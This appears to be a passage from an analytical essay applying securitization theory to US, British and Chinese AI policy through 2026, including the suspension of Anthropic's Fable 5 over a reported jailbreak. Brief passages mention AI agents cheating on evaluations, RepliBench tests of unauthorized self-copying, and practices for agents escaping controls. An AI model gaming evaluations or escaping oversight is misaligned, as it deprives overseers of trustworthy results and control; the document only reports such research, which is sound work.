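The second action followed an order that seemed to rule it out. On 2 June 2026, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump told the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Trump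 wrote that his administration refused to stifle innovation and that nothing in this part of the order authorized mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government sent Anthropic an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5, which the company had launched that week, or the related Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The clause in the June order did not prevent this, because it limited only the powers that the order itself created, and officials were relying on other national security authorities.

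The letter contained no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* that the company described the technique as asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, that other public models could find them too, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases.

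Two days before the directive, Anthropic had called for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks. It objected that officials had not followed a fair process based on evidence. Its distinction between having the power and using it fairly is close to the one the Copenhagen School draws between politicized and securitized issues.

The directive is the best American example of an extraordinary measure. LBC notes that export controls had focused for years on the chips and tools behind AI rather than on foreign access to AI itself. The Biden administration wrote a rule in January 2025 controlling the weights of the most advanced closed models, but Trump's officials dropped it before companies had to comply. In June 2026 the government cut off hundreds of millions of potential users from a product within hours, without disclosing most of its reasons.

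There is little evidence for the rest of a securitization. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, publicly supported putting national security first and wrote that some things mattered more than "revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation". She claimed priority for security, as the grammar of security requires, but did not describe a threat to survival. Congress had long ago delegated export powers to the executive and did not vote on the directive. Anthropic complied under protest, which does not count as acceptance. The only plausible audience was inside the executive branch. That could be enough on Floyd's 2016 account, but outsiders cannot check how officials justified the directive to one another.

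The suspension was also short. Anthropic released an upgraded model, Fable 5.1, on 1 September, so the government had apparently dropped or narrowed its objection by then.

### After the shock

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was the kind of shock that Leicht and Aschenbrenner had thought might bring the government in, but Washington's response was mild. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (Hindustan Times) quotes the companies' promise to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The accord names no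 enemy and is meant to make accidents less likely, so it is much closer to Corry's riskification than to securitization.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies set deadlines on 3 December. Each company would hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. At the same meeting, officials repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". They used their authority to calm people about an alarming subject.

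The White House was also considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Even a binding accord could still be ordinary regulation. The accord may be less voluntary than it looks, at least for Anthropic, which signed it three months after a single letter made the company withdraw its best models.

On the day of the accord, the Associated Press reported, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI and signed an order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in most federal documents. The order's text, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, describes AI's promise and "limitless opportunities" and does not mention a threat. The newspaper presents the new name as an attempt to improve the technology's image. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands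 AI As "Super Intelligence"*, the legal definition stays the same for now. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, which includes spam filters. The new term in a federal document is therefore not a reliable sign of alarm about AGI.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, is less warlike than its name suggests. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it jointly with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) quotes Clayton as saying that "the risk of not being first is high", because coming second would increase the dangers, particularly from adversaries, while being first would help the country deal with them. A senior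 official is now making Aschenbrenner's argument, although Clayton left out the point of no return.

Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the Force must produce a report within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027, and suggest how the government could respond better under its existing powers. Trump also asked it to talk to consumers and religious organizations, which was not required of General Groves on the Manhattan Project. The choice of Clayton still matters because it moves leadership of AI policy from a venture capitalist, the first AI czar David Sacks, to an intelligence official. Leicht would count that as a step along his scale.

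Hindustan Times reports that Trump had meanwhile called warnings about AI a hoax several times. Much of the public seems more worried than he is. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* cites a poll in which 17% of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and another 46% thought it significantly or moderately likely. Securitization usually involves a leader trying to alarm a public that has not noticed a danger. In this case, most of the public already thinks the danger at least moderately likely, while the president, who alone could declare the emergency, dismisses the warnings.

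People with such fears do not necessarily accept emergency measures. A Quinnipiac poll found that 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails for AI, which an ordinary law could provide. But a later president who wanted emergency powers would have some groundwork to build on, and governors might use such powers over AI first. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, points out that many state emergency laws cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, and let a governor suspend regulations and commandeer private property. It wants legislatures to require objective, verifiable findings before a governor can use these powers over AI.

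### China

In March 2025 Leicht saw little sign that the Chinese Communist Party was running China's AI laboratories. The Party gave them strategic funding and high-level attention, as it does for car makers and infrastructure builders, but it controls its main military contractors far more closely. He thought competition with the United States might be more like Huawei against Apple than like a contest between two makers of fighter aircraft. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is consistent with this view. It is an industrial policy that sets targets for how widely people and firms should use AI agents and similar products, at 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030.

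There are signs of routine securitization too. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) describes a Chinese strategy called military-civil fusion, in which nominally commercial firms with close ties to the armed forces and intelligence services learn from open research worldwide and pass what they learn to military programmes. A foreign company that works with Alibaba cannot easily tell whether it is dealing with an ordinary business or one of these firms, and Max argues that this uncertainty is useful to Beijing.

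Checking whether a government has broken its normal rules works badly for a state like China. A 2017 law already obliges Chinese organizations to support intelligence work, so officials who want a laboratory's help seldom need an exception. A government demand for a company's newest model might be extraordinary in the United States but routine in China. The absence of a declared emergency is therefore weaker evidence about China than about the United States. A secret AGI programme could also exist without leaving any of the public evidence that Leicht looked for.

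The United States and China took one precaution together. Axios reported that on 25 September 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China called the latter an AI dialogue. These steps did not lead the two governments to govern AI jointly. Four days later, according to Cybernews, Trump said that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already argued at the UN Security Council against new international bodies that might constrain innovation.

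### Why some claims succeed

Max theorizes that security claims about AI are more likely to succeed when they concern "high-AGI", the systems that states build for defence and intelligence, than "low-AGI", the commercial systems that the public uses. Max borrows from psychology the idea that people think about distant things in the abstract and about familiar things in detail. Engineers who work with a model every day know its limitations and failures, which gives them reason to doubt a speaker who calls it a threat to civilization. Almost nobody has used a rival's secret military system, so a frightening description of one meets little resistance.

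According to Max, officials can more easily turn a commercial technology into a strategic one when it comes close to offering a decisive military advantage, when security agencies can classify information and restrict access, and when an existing rivalry has made the audience receptive. Max counts the October 2022 American export controls on advanced chips as a success of this kind.

The Fable 5 directive partly fits the theory. Anthropic answered the officials with the kind of practical detail that Max would expect from people who know a product well. This made no difference at the time, because the officials did not need engineers or customers to agree with them. Familiarity protects a technology only when the people familiar with it are the ones who must be persuaded. The condition about access fits better, since the officials could act on a danger that they had not described in writing.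 The NSA's classified tests could strengthen the officials' position if those tests became the main evidence about which models are dangerous.

Rivalry has not had the effect Max suggests. Most American officials already believe in a race with China, and under Trump that belief has mainly supported deregulation. Models improved greatly between March 2025 and the end of 2026, yet the new security measures were mostly about hacking. Officials seem to react much more to specific abilities that fall within an agency's existing concerns than to the general prospect of AGI. Max does not say how close to a decisive advantage the technology must come, so a defender of the theory could always reply that it has not come close enough.

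The evidence is mixed for Leicht's hypothesis that forecasts of securitization help to bring it about. The comparison with the Manhattan Project appeared in Aschenbrenner's essays, then in the Commission's recommendation, and then in a presidential order seventeen months after the essays. But the order used it to describe a computing platform for scientists. The two actions against Anthropic grew out of a contract dispute and a reported jailbreak, and neither seems to have depended on anyone's forecast of a government AGI project.

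Leicht also suspected that some people who predict securitization only mean that AI will be a very big deal, and use the language of security to say so. Trump's references to the Manhattan Project seem to fit this description. The influence that Leicht worries about works slowly, so twenty-one months may be too short to rule it out.

### Judgements

In the table, "move only" means that a speaker used the language of security or emergency but no matching measures followed. "Partial acceptance" means that officials gave security bodies a larger role within normal rules. Sanders made the plainest claim about survival but had no power to act on it, while the officials who took exceptional measures made no such claim in public.

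| Measure | Claim about survival | Who accepted it | Normal rules | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security memorandum, October 2024 | No, a warning about losing ground | Defence and intelligence agencies | Kept | Partial acceptance |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | No, a claim about dominance | The executive branch | Kept | Move only |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Only through the Manhattan Project comparison | The Energy Department, with funding left to Congress | Kept | Move only |
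| Blacklisting of Anthropic, 2026 | No | The Defense Department | Stretched | Exceptional measure, but not about AGI |
| Order on advanced AI, June 2026 | No, a concern about hacking | The NSA and other agencies | Kept, with voluntary access | Partial acceptance |
| Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | None in public | Officials only, with Anthropic complying under protest | Stretched or broken | Exceptional measure, apparently over by September |
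| White House Accord, September 2026 | No | Six companies | Kept | No securitizing move, closer to riskification |
| US-China dialogue, September 2026 | No | Both governments, within limits | Kept | No securitizing move, closer to riskification |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Weak, the risk of not being first | The executive branch | Kept | Partial acceptance |
| Sanders's speech, December 2026 | Yes, on behalf of humanity | Nobody with the power to act | Kept | Move only |
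| Chinese AI policy since 2024 | None prominent in public | Unclear | Hard to apply | Partial acceptance, through routine |

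## The renaming of AI safety institutes

In November 2023 Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that would test advanced AI models and study their dangers. By mid-2025 both governments had dropped "safety" from the name, but only Britain replaced it with "security". The official documents describe two rather different changes, though critics often treat them as one and take them as a sign that security officials were taking charge of AI.

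### London chooses "security"

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the risks he had in mind: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, which oversees policing, partly on ways to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. The institute would also work with the Defence Ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

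Much of *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* was about the economy, despite the military setting. Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and promised jobs and higher productivity, provided that Britain could mitigate the risks. On the same day, his department announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services.

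Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He said his department would deal with bias outside the institute, through a separate research competition and its work on AI assurance. He had told the institute to test models from any country, "open or closed". He also cited a warning from the International AI Safety Report that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The institute's remit therefore still included AI that escapes human control, although many people associate that danger with "safety".

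Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that its focus "from the start has been on security". Kyle also said that its work would not change, which was hard to reconcile with the new team and "renewed focus" he was announcing. In the written statement *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), the government claimed that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had.

Hogarth was partly right. In 2023 the advisory board of the taskforce that became the institute included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. But the government's first plan for the institute also covered harms to society, and gave it the mission of minimizing surprise "to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, found that the institute later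 replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public materials and dropped phrases such as "unequal outcomes" and "public accountability". The institute's concerns had included weapons and cyberattacks from the start, but the new name came with a narrower description of its other concerns.

### Washington chooses "standards and innovation"

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency best known for measurement. Lutnick complained in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He wanted less regulation, whereas Wæver, who had also warned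 of this kind of abuse, wanted more political debate.

Lutnick nevertheless gave the centre a good deal of security work. It would test for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, look for backdoors and covert influence in adversaries' AI systems, and coordinate with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. It would also represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, a task that has little to do with safety or security.

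Lutnick limited the centre to leading *unclassified* evaluations, but Biden's memorandum of October 2024 had already assigned classified tests of hacking ability to the NSA and classified nuclear tests to the Energy Department. A month after the memorandum, the institute set up a taskforce on national security risks with several of the same departments. This supports MacKenzie's view in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, which welcomed the announcement as a continuation of the core mission under a new name.

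CAISI's priorities had changed more than its tests. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) gave it five focus areas that show little sign of its origin as a safety institute: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries.

After Trump's "super intelligence" order of September 2026, the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is nearly identical to Lutnick's, except that the centre now studies "adversary SI systems".

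| | Britain before February 2025 | Britain afterwards | United States before June 2025 | United States afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, harms to society, weak safeguards, loss of control | Weapons, cyberattacks, serious crime, loss of control | National security, public safety, individual rights | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, flaws in foreign models |
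| Topics officials ruled out | None stated | Bias and freedom of speech | None stated | Risks that are not "demonstrable" |
| Security partners | Intelligence and national security officials | The same, with closer defence links and a joint team with the Home Office | Defence, energy, homeland security and the NSA | The same departments and the wider intelligence community |
| Home | Science and technology department | The same, then the Cabinet Office from July 2026 | NIST | NIST |

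Neither American renaming brought much money. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, the centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the previous two years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds a $10 million loan over two years, which brings the annual total to about $15 million, and estimates that the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. A House bill would give the centre $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the work needs closer to $100 million. A government that saw AGI as an emergency might be expected to spend more on its main public body for testing it, although it could be putting the money into classified work.

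### The other institutes

In 2024 nine governments and the European Union formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to share research and test models together. Rachovitsa writes that Britain and the United States proposed renaming it and that the other members refused. The director of South Korea's institute said of the change in British and American policy that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear". The United States did not take part in the second and third joint tests, while Britain helped lead both.

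In December 2025, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. They dropped "safety" without replacing it with "security", and described the institutes' work in terms that members could accept whatever they thought the main danger was.

### What critics made of the names

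The AI Now Institute, a research organization often critical of the AI industry, responded on the day of the British announcement. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), thought the partnership with the defence laboratory meant that the government was turning to advanced AI for defence and national security. She welcomed signs that the British institute might examine such systems, but feared that superficial checks would give them "a clean chit before they are ready", and wanted evaluators independent of industry partnerships. The Ada Lovelace Institute, another research organization, was more worried about the topics Kyle had excluded, and warned that a narrower remit would leave many harms to people and society unaddressed.

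Rachovitsa goes further, arguing that both bodies now focus only on security risks and that the two governments are erasing the vocabulary of AI safety. She reports that NIST told scientists working with CAISI to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. This is good evidence of political pressure on the research. But her definition of AI security, as protecting AI systems from outside attackers, does not fit the British institute, which mainly studies what AI could do to people. The warning in Kyle's letter about the models themselves also contradicts her claim that only security risks remain, at least if "security" has her narrow meaning. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) says almost the opposite, that the change reflects a broader mandate covering both safety and security. The new name is a poor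 guide to the institute's work, since it has been read as both a narrowing and a broadening.

Carvao (2025) sees a shift in the United States from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. This reading is easier to support because it largely repeats what Lutnick said he was doing.

Most of these critics describe a change in priorities, which falls short of securitization in the Copenhagen School's sense. Kyle came closest to a securitizing move when he promised to protect citizens from people who would use AI against Britain's "institutions, democratic values, and way of life". He named something to protect and a loosely defined enemy, but he proposed a research team rather than emergency measures.

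### How safe is safe enough?

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) makes a more technical argument about what happens when people in AI and defence change the meaning of safety. In engineering, according to the paper, somebody first has to decide how much risk a society will tolerate from a particular use of a system. That decision sets a risk threshold, above which someone must act. Engineers then test whether the system stays below it.

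This idea comes from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. He also noted that people do not simply add up harm. They may think it worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to be disabled for a day each. He thought that democracies took account of such judgements about individuals, while autocracies and armies gave more weight to the welfare of the regime or organization. In a democracy, therefore, a technologist should measure the risks and let others decide whether they are acceptable.

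Engineers can define the threshold precisely. On one common scale, a level 2 safety system fails between 0.1% and 1% of the times it is needed, and a level 3 system fails between 0.01% and 0.1%. An emergency shutdown system that fails once in 500 attempts, or 0.2% of the time, is acceptable in a plant that requires level 2 but not in one that requires level 3. A safety case of the kind Hastings-Woodhouse proposes has to show that the system meets a threshold somebody has already set.

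Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have quietly dropped that first decision. The companies now use "safety" to mean that a model does what people intend, or that dangerous capabilities do not spread. A company may promise that its model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without saying what counts as one or what probability would be acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West also complain that Google DeepMind uses safety cases to help set the target, when a safety case should show that a system meets a target derived elsewhere. The companies therefore choose both the target and how to test whether they have met it.

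The idea of a race with China lowers safety standards further. If delay is the greatest danger, an unreliable system can seem better than none, and officials may buy it because the familiar terms "safety case" and "red-teaming" make it sound as though it has met military standards. But an adversary might tamper with such a system's training data or extract secrets from it, and its errors could lead soldiers to attack the wrong target. The United States would then have weakened its defences out of fear of falling behind, which is why Khlaaf and Myers West call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. They cite the US Navy's chief information officer, who warned that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use.

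This argument applies only indirectly to the renamings. Khlaaf and Myers West object to putting security threats ahead of safety hazards, but they mention the British institute only briefly. Their main complaint about it is that it tests general capabilities, which it also did under its old name. They trace the mistake to AI researchers, who gave "safety" a new meaning well before governments renamed the institutes.

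Their case is strongest for military systems with a defined purpose. An army that wants software to select targets can set an acceptable error rate and test the software under realistic conditions. The case is weaker for a general model before release, when nobody knows all its uses. A tester who checks whether such a model could help a novice make a nerve agent isn't certifying it for a particular use, so the lack of a failure rate matters less. But their central point still holds, because someone has to decide how much help is too much, and neither renaming settled who that should be.

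### What the British institute went on to publish

The institute's later work narrowed somewhat, but less than the critics expected. Its first grant fund after the renaming, announced in the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, offered up to £200,000 for research on preventing misuse, protecting critical industries and keeping highly capable systems under human control. In April 2025 its researchers published RepliBench, which tests for the skills an AI system would need to copy itself without permission. In July the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. These are classic AI safety topics that an ordinary crime or defence agency would be unlikely to study.

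Persuasion is the clearest test case because it is close to the questions of speech and opinion that Kyle had ruled out. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, several of them at the institute, had nearly 77,000 people discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models. They found that training a model specifically to persuade could make it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions could make it up to 27% more so. Tailoring arguments to each person had a smaller effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The study appeared as a preprint in July 2025 and in *Science* that December.

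Rachovitsa thought the institute's new research agenda left little room for work on human influence. This study is evidence against that view, as is the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which included a survey of how many people turn to chatbots for emotional support. But some of this research must have begun under the old name, so it cannot show what the institute would start now. Work on unequal treatment is much harder to find, as Kyle intended.

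The institute also continued to make results public. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart had published joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Transformer found that, in 2026, OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had discovered, and none that CAISI had. These summaries are less independent than separate reports, because the company writes the rest of the document and decides when to release it, but outsiders can still learn from them what a government tester found.

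The institute's ties to the security world also grew. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became its interim director. A Paris School researcher would give this appointment more weight than the change of name. So far, though, security professionals do not seem to have made the institute noticeably more secretive.

In July 2026 the government moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, rather than to the Home Office or the Defence Ministry. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* also places AI strategy and the adoption of AI in public services there. Future pressure on the testers may therefore come as much from colleagues who want ministries to use more AI as from spies. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute*, the institute's mission is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks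 posed by advanced AI", which would also fit its old name.

### What Washington stopped publishing

For about a year after its renaming, CAISI also published a fair amount. NIST lists an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, an agreement to help test AI that federal agencies buy, and a report on monitoring AI systems after release. CAISI researchers wrote about AI agents that cheat on evaluations. CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, in September 2025, measured how often they repeated the Chinese Communist Party's account of events. This suggests that officials who had accused their predecessors of censorship were willing to study political speech when a rival's model produced it.

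This openness declined sharply in 2026. In April the White House forced out the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took down an announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration implemented Trump's 2 June order. The centre continued to test models internally.

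That order's tests of hacking ability are classified, and the NSA has the final word on them. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that there is a reason for secrecy, since an adversary who saw the tests could work out which attacks the government can detect. But she points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, no role. Outside researchers cannot find out where the threshold lies or whether officials apply it consistently. This resembles what Khlaaf and Myers West feared, except that a security agency, rather than a company, now sets the threshold in secret.

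Officials finished the voluntary testing framework by early August and kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither the government nor a company has to release the results of a review, or even say that one took place. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House's cyber office then declined to hand over key documents.

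The halt was only partial. NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on 16 June, after officials had told the centre to stop. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes how the centre, under its newest name, helped the American company Scale AI develop a 600-question chemistry test. The centre also joined the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency in publishing ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that escape their controls during training or testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the advice ranges from watching for unexpected activity to notifying the government. The public nevertheless lost much of its information about how American models performed.

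The centre has lost influence as well as its audience. Transformer reports that CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the export control directive of 12 June, but its results seem to have had little effect on the decision. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

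### Four explanations

Kyle and Lutnick renamed the institutes under ordinary ministerial authority, without declaring an emergency. They broke no rule and did not claim that national survival depended on the change. Kyle followed routine procedure in placing his letter in the libraries of both Houses of Parliament.

Much of the British change was political rebranding. A few days before Munich, at the AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance had said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the summit's joint statement. Rachovitsa concludes that Britain was aligning itself with the new American priorities. The timing is consistent with that conclusion, but Britain said that the statement did not deal adequately with national security, and its ministers also had domestic reasons to want an institute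 that sounded tough on crime and good for growth.

Deregulation better explains the renaming in Washington, at least as a statement of intent. Changing the name did not remove any regulation, because the institute had never had power over companies. But Lutnick used the occasion to promise innovators fewer limits, and he gave the centre the job of resisting foreign rules. The administration's later policy did not match that promise. A year later it was blocking Anthropic's models and building a classified testing system.

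The evidence for routine securitization is moderate in Britain, where it consists of staff, partnerships and a joint team with the Home Office. It is stronger in the United States but has little to do with the renaming there. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed for security to count for more in testing, companies such as OpenAI defended CAISI, and David Sacks warned against slowing releases. Balzacq and colleagues describe this kind of contest over who may define a danger. The security side gained influence a year after Lutnick's announcement, largely by bypassing CAISI instead of taking it over.

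Congress could still move the centre out of NIST. The House bill on the centre's funding also calls for a study of such a move, and Transformer's sources say that some lawmakers have considered the Energy Department, the State Department or the Pentagon. On Leicht's scale, a move to the Pentagon would count as a transfer to security bodies, even if the centre kept "innovation" in its name.

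## Protecting the nation or protecting humanity

Britain's first plan for its AI Safety Institute included the aim of minimizing surprise "to the UK and humanity", which implies that one institute could protect both. Some scholars doubt that governments can. They argue that when a state treats a danger to everyone as a contest with its rivals, it usually leaves the danger in place or makes it worse. If they are right, an American government that raced China to AGI for national survival would be less able to protect anyone, including Americans, from AGI itself.

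### Security above the level of the state

In 1995 Wæver saw little value in the phrase "global security". Buzan and Wæver took the larger scale more seriously in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (2009). The Copenhagen School had concentrated on the middle level of world politics, where states and similar groups deal with one another as friends or enemies. Such groups easily come to see each other as threats, whereas a speaker who claims to defend a single person or the whole world has trouble finding an audience. But some security claims, which Buzan and Wæver called macrosecuritizations, operate above the level of states and link many of their conflicts.

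The referent object of a macrosecuritization is larger than a state, such as a civilization or all humanity. The Cold War is the standard example. In *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity’s Survival*, Lewis-Jones quotes Buzan and Wæver's description of an overarching securitization that "relates, organises and possibly subsumes" many smaller ones. For instance, a civil war in Angola became a front in the struggle between communism and the free world, so foreign governments sent weapons and soldiers.

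The Copenhagen School calls securitizations that interlock in this way a security constellation. Wæver (2017), in *Afterword*, explains the idea using the Arctic, where Russia and the United States watch each other's nuclear forces, Indigenous peoples defend their cultures, and campaigners warn about the climate. A claim about one of these can set off claims about the others. Greenpeace's campaign to save the Arctic from Shell also affected the interests of the United States and Greenland, whether Greenpeace meant it to or not.

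A macrosecuritization doesn't have to protect everyone. Aschenbrenner excludes China from the "free world" and casts it as the enemy. Humanity securitization includes everyone, so the threat has to be something other than a foreign people, in this case advanced AI. Buzan and Wæver knew of attempts to make all humankind the referent object, first over nuclear war and later over the environment. They judged in 2009 that this level "has rarely been able to compete with the middle-scale", though they thought that could change.

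### Sears's theory of failure

Suppose Countries A and B both have nuclear missiles, and each president tells her people that the other country's missiles threaten them. Scientists then warn that smoke from a nuclear war would block the sun and starve people everywhere, which is known as nuclear winter. If both presidents come to fear the smoke more than they fear each other, they have a shared reason to disarm, but otherwise they will keep their missiles.

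The international relations scholar Nathan Sears studied contests of this kind. He called the scientists' framing humanity securitization and the presidents' framing national securitization. In his dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, he asked why states keep failing to act on threats to humankind.

Sears defined macrosecuritization failure as a case in which someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue presents it as an existential threat to humanity and offers hope of survival through extraordinary action, but states do not respond in a way "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger". Success by this definition requires the danger to shrink, whereas under the test that Floyd and the Copenhagen School argue about, a securitization can succeed even if its measures achieve nothing.

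No world government can speak for humanity or act on its behalf, so in Sears's theory the great powers decide the outcome. If they agree that the shared threat comes first, macrosecuritization can succeed. If they are rivals who each put the nation first, it fails. He named three variables that influence which framing prevails:

- The stability of the distribution of power among states. A state that is losing ground, or expects to gain it, has more reason to distrust an agreement that would fix everyone's position.
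- The power and interests of domestic securitizing actors, such as scientists, generals or companies, who compete to persuade the government.
- The beliefs of political leaders about which threats are real and which are worst.

When these conditions favour the national framing, fear of the other state outweighs fear of the common danger. The theory is sensible, but Sears's abstract does not rank the variables, so an analyst could explain almost any failure by pointing to whichever variable was unfavourable.

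### The bomb, germ weapons and AI

Sears examined three cases at length, beginning with the attempt to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946. Leading scientists and many politicians supported the idea, and some called for a world government. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. He opened with the words "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead." Lewis-Jones (2025) places this line at the head of *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security*.

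Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would own or manage every part of the atomic industry that could lead to a bomb, starting with the mines. It would have wide powers of inspection, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come first. During the negotiations that July, the United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific. At the end of the year, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the plan, but Poland and the Soviet Union, which could veto it in the Security Council, abstained.

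All three variables were unfavourable in 1946. The United States had a monopoly that the Soviet Union was working hard to end. At home, the scientists who wanted international control were losing influence to officials who wanted to keep the weapon. As for the leaders' beliefs, *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in* describes Truman as only half persuaded by international control and says Stalin seems never to have considered it. The case shows that a humanity framing can fail even after it reaches the top of a government.

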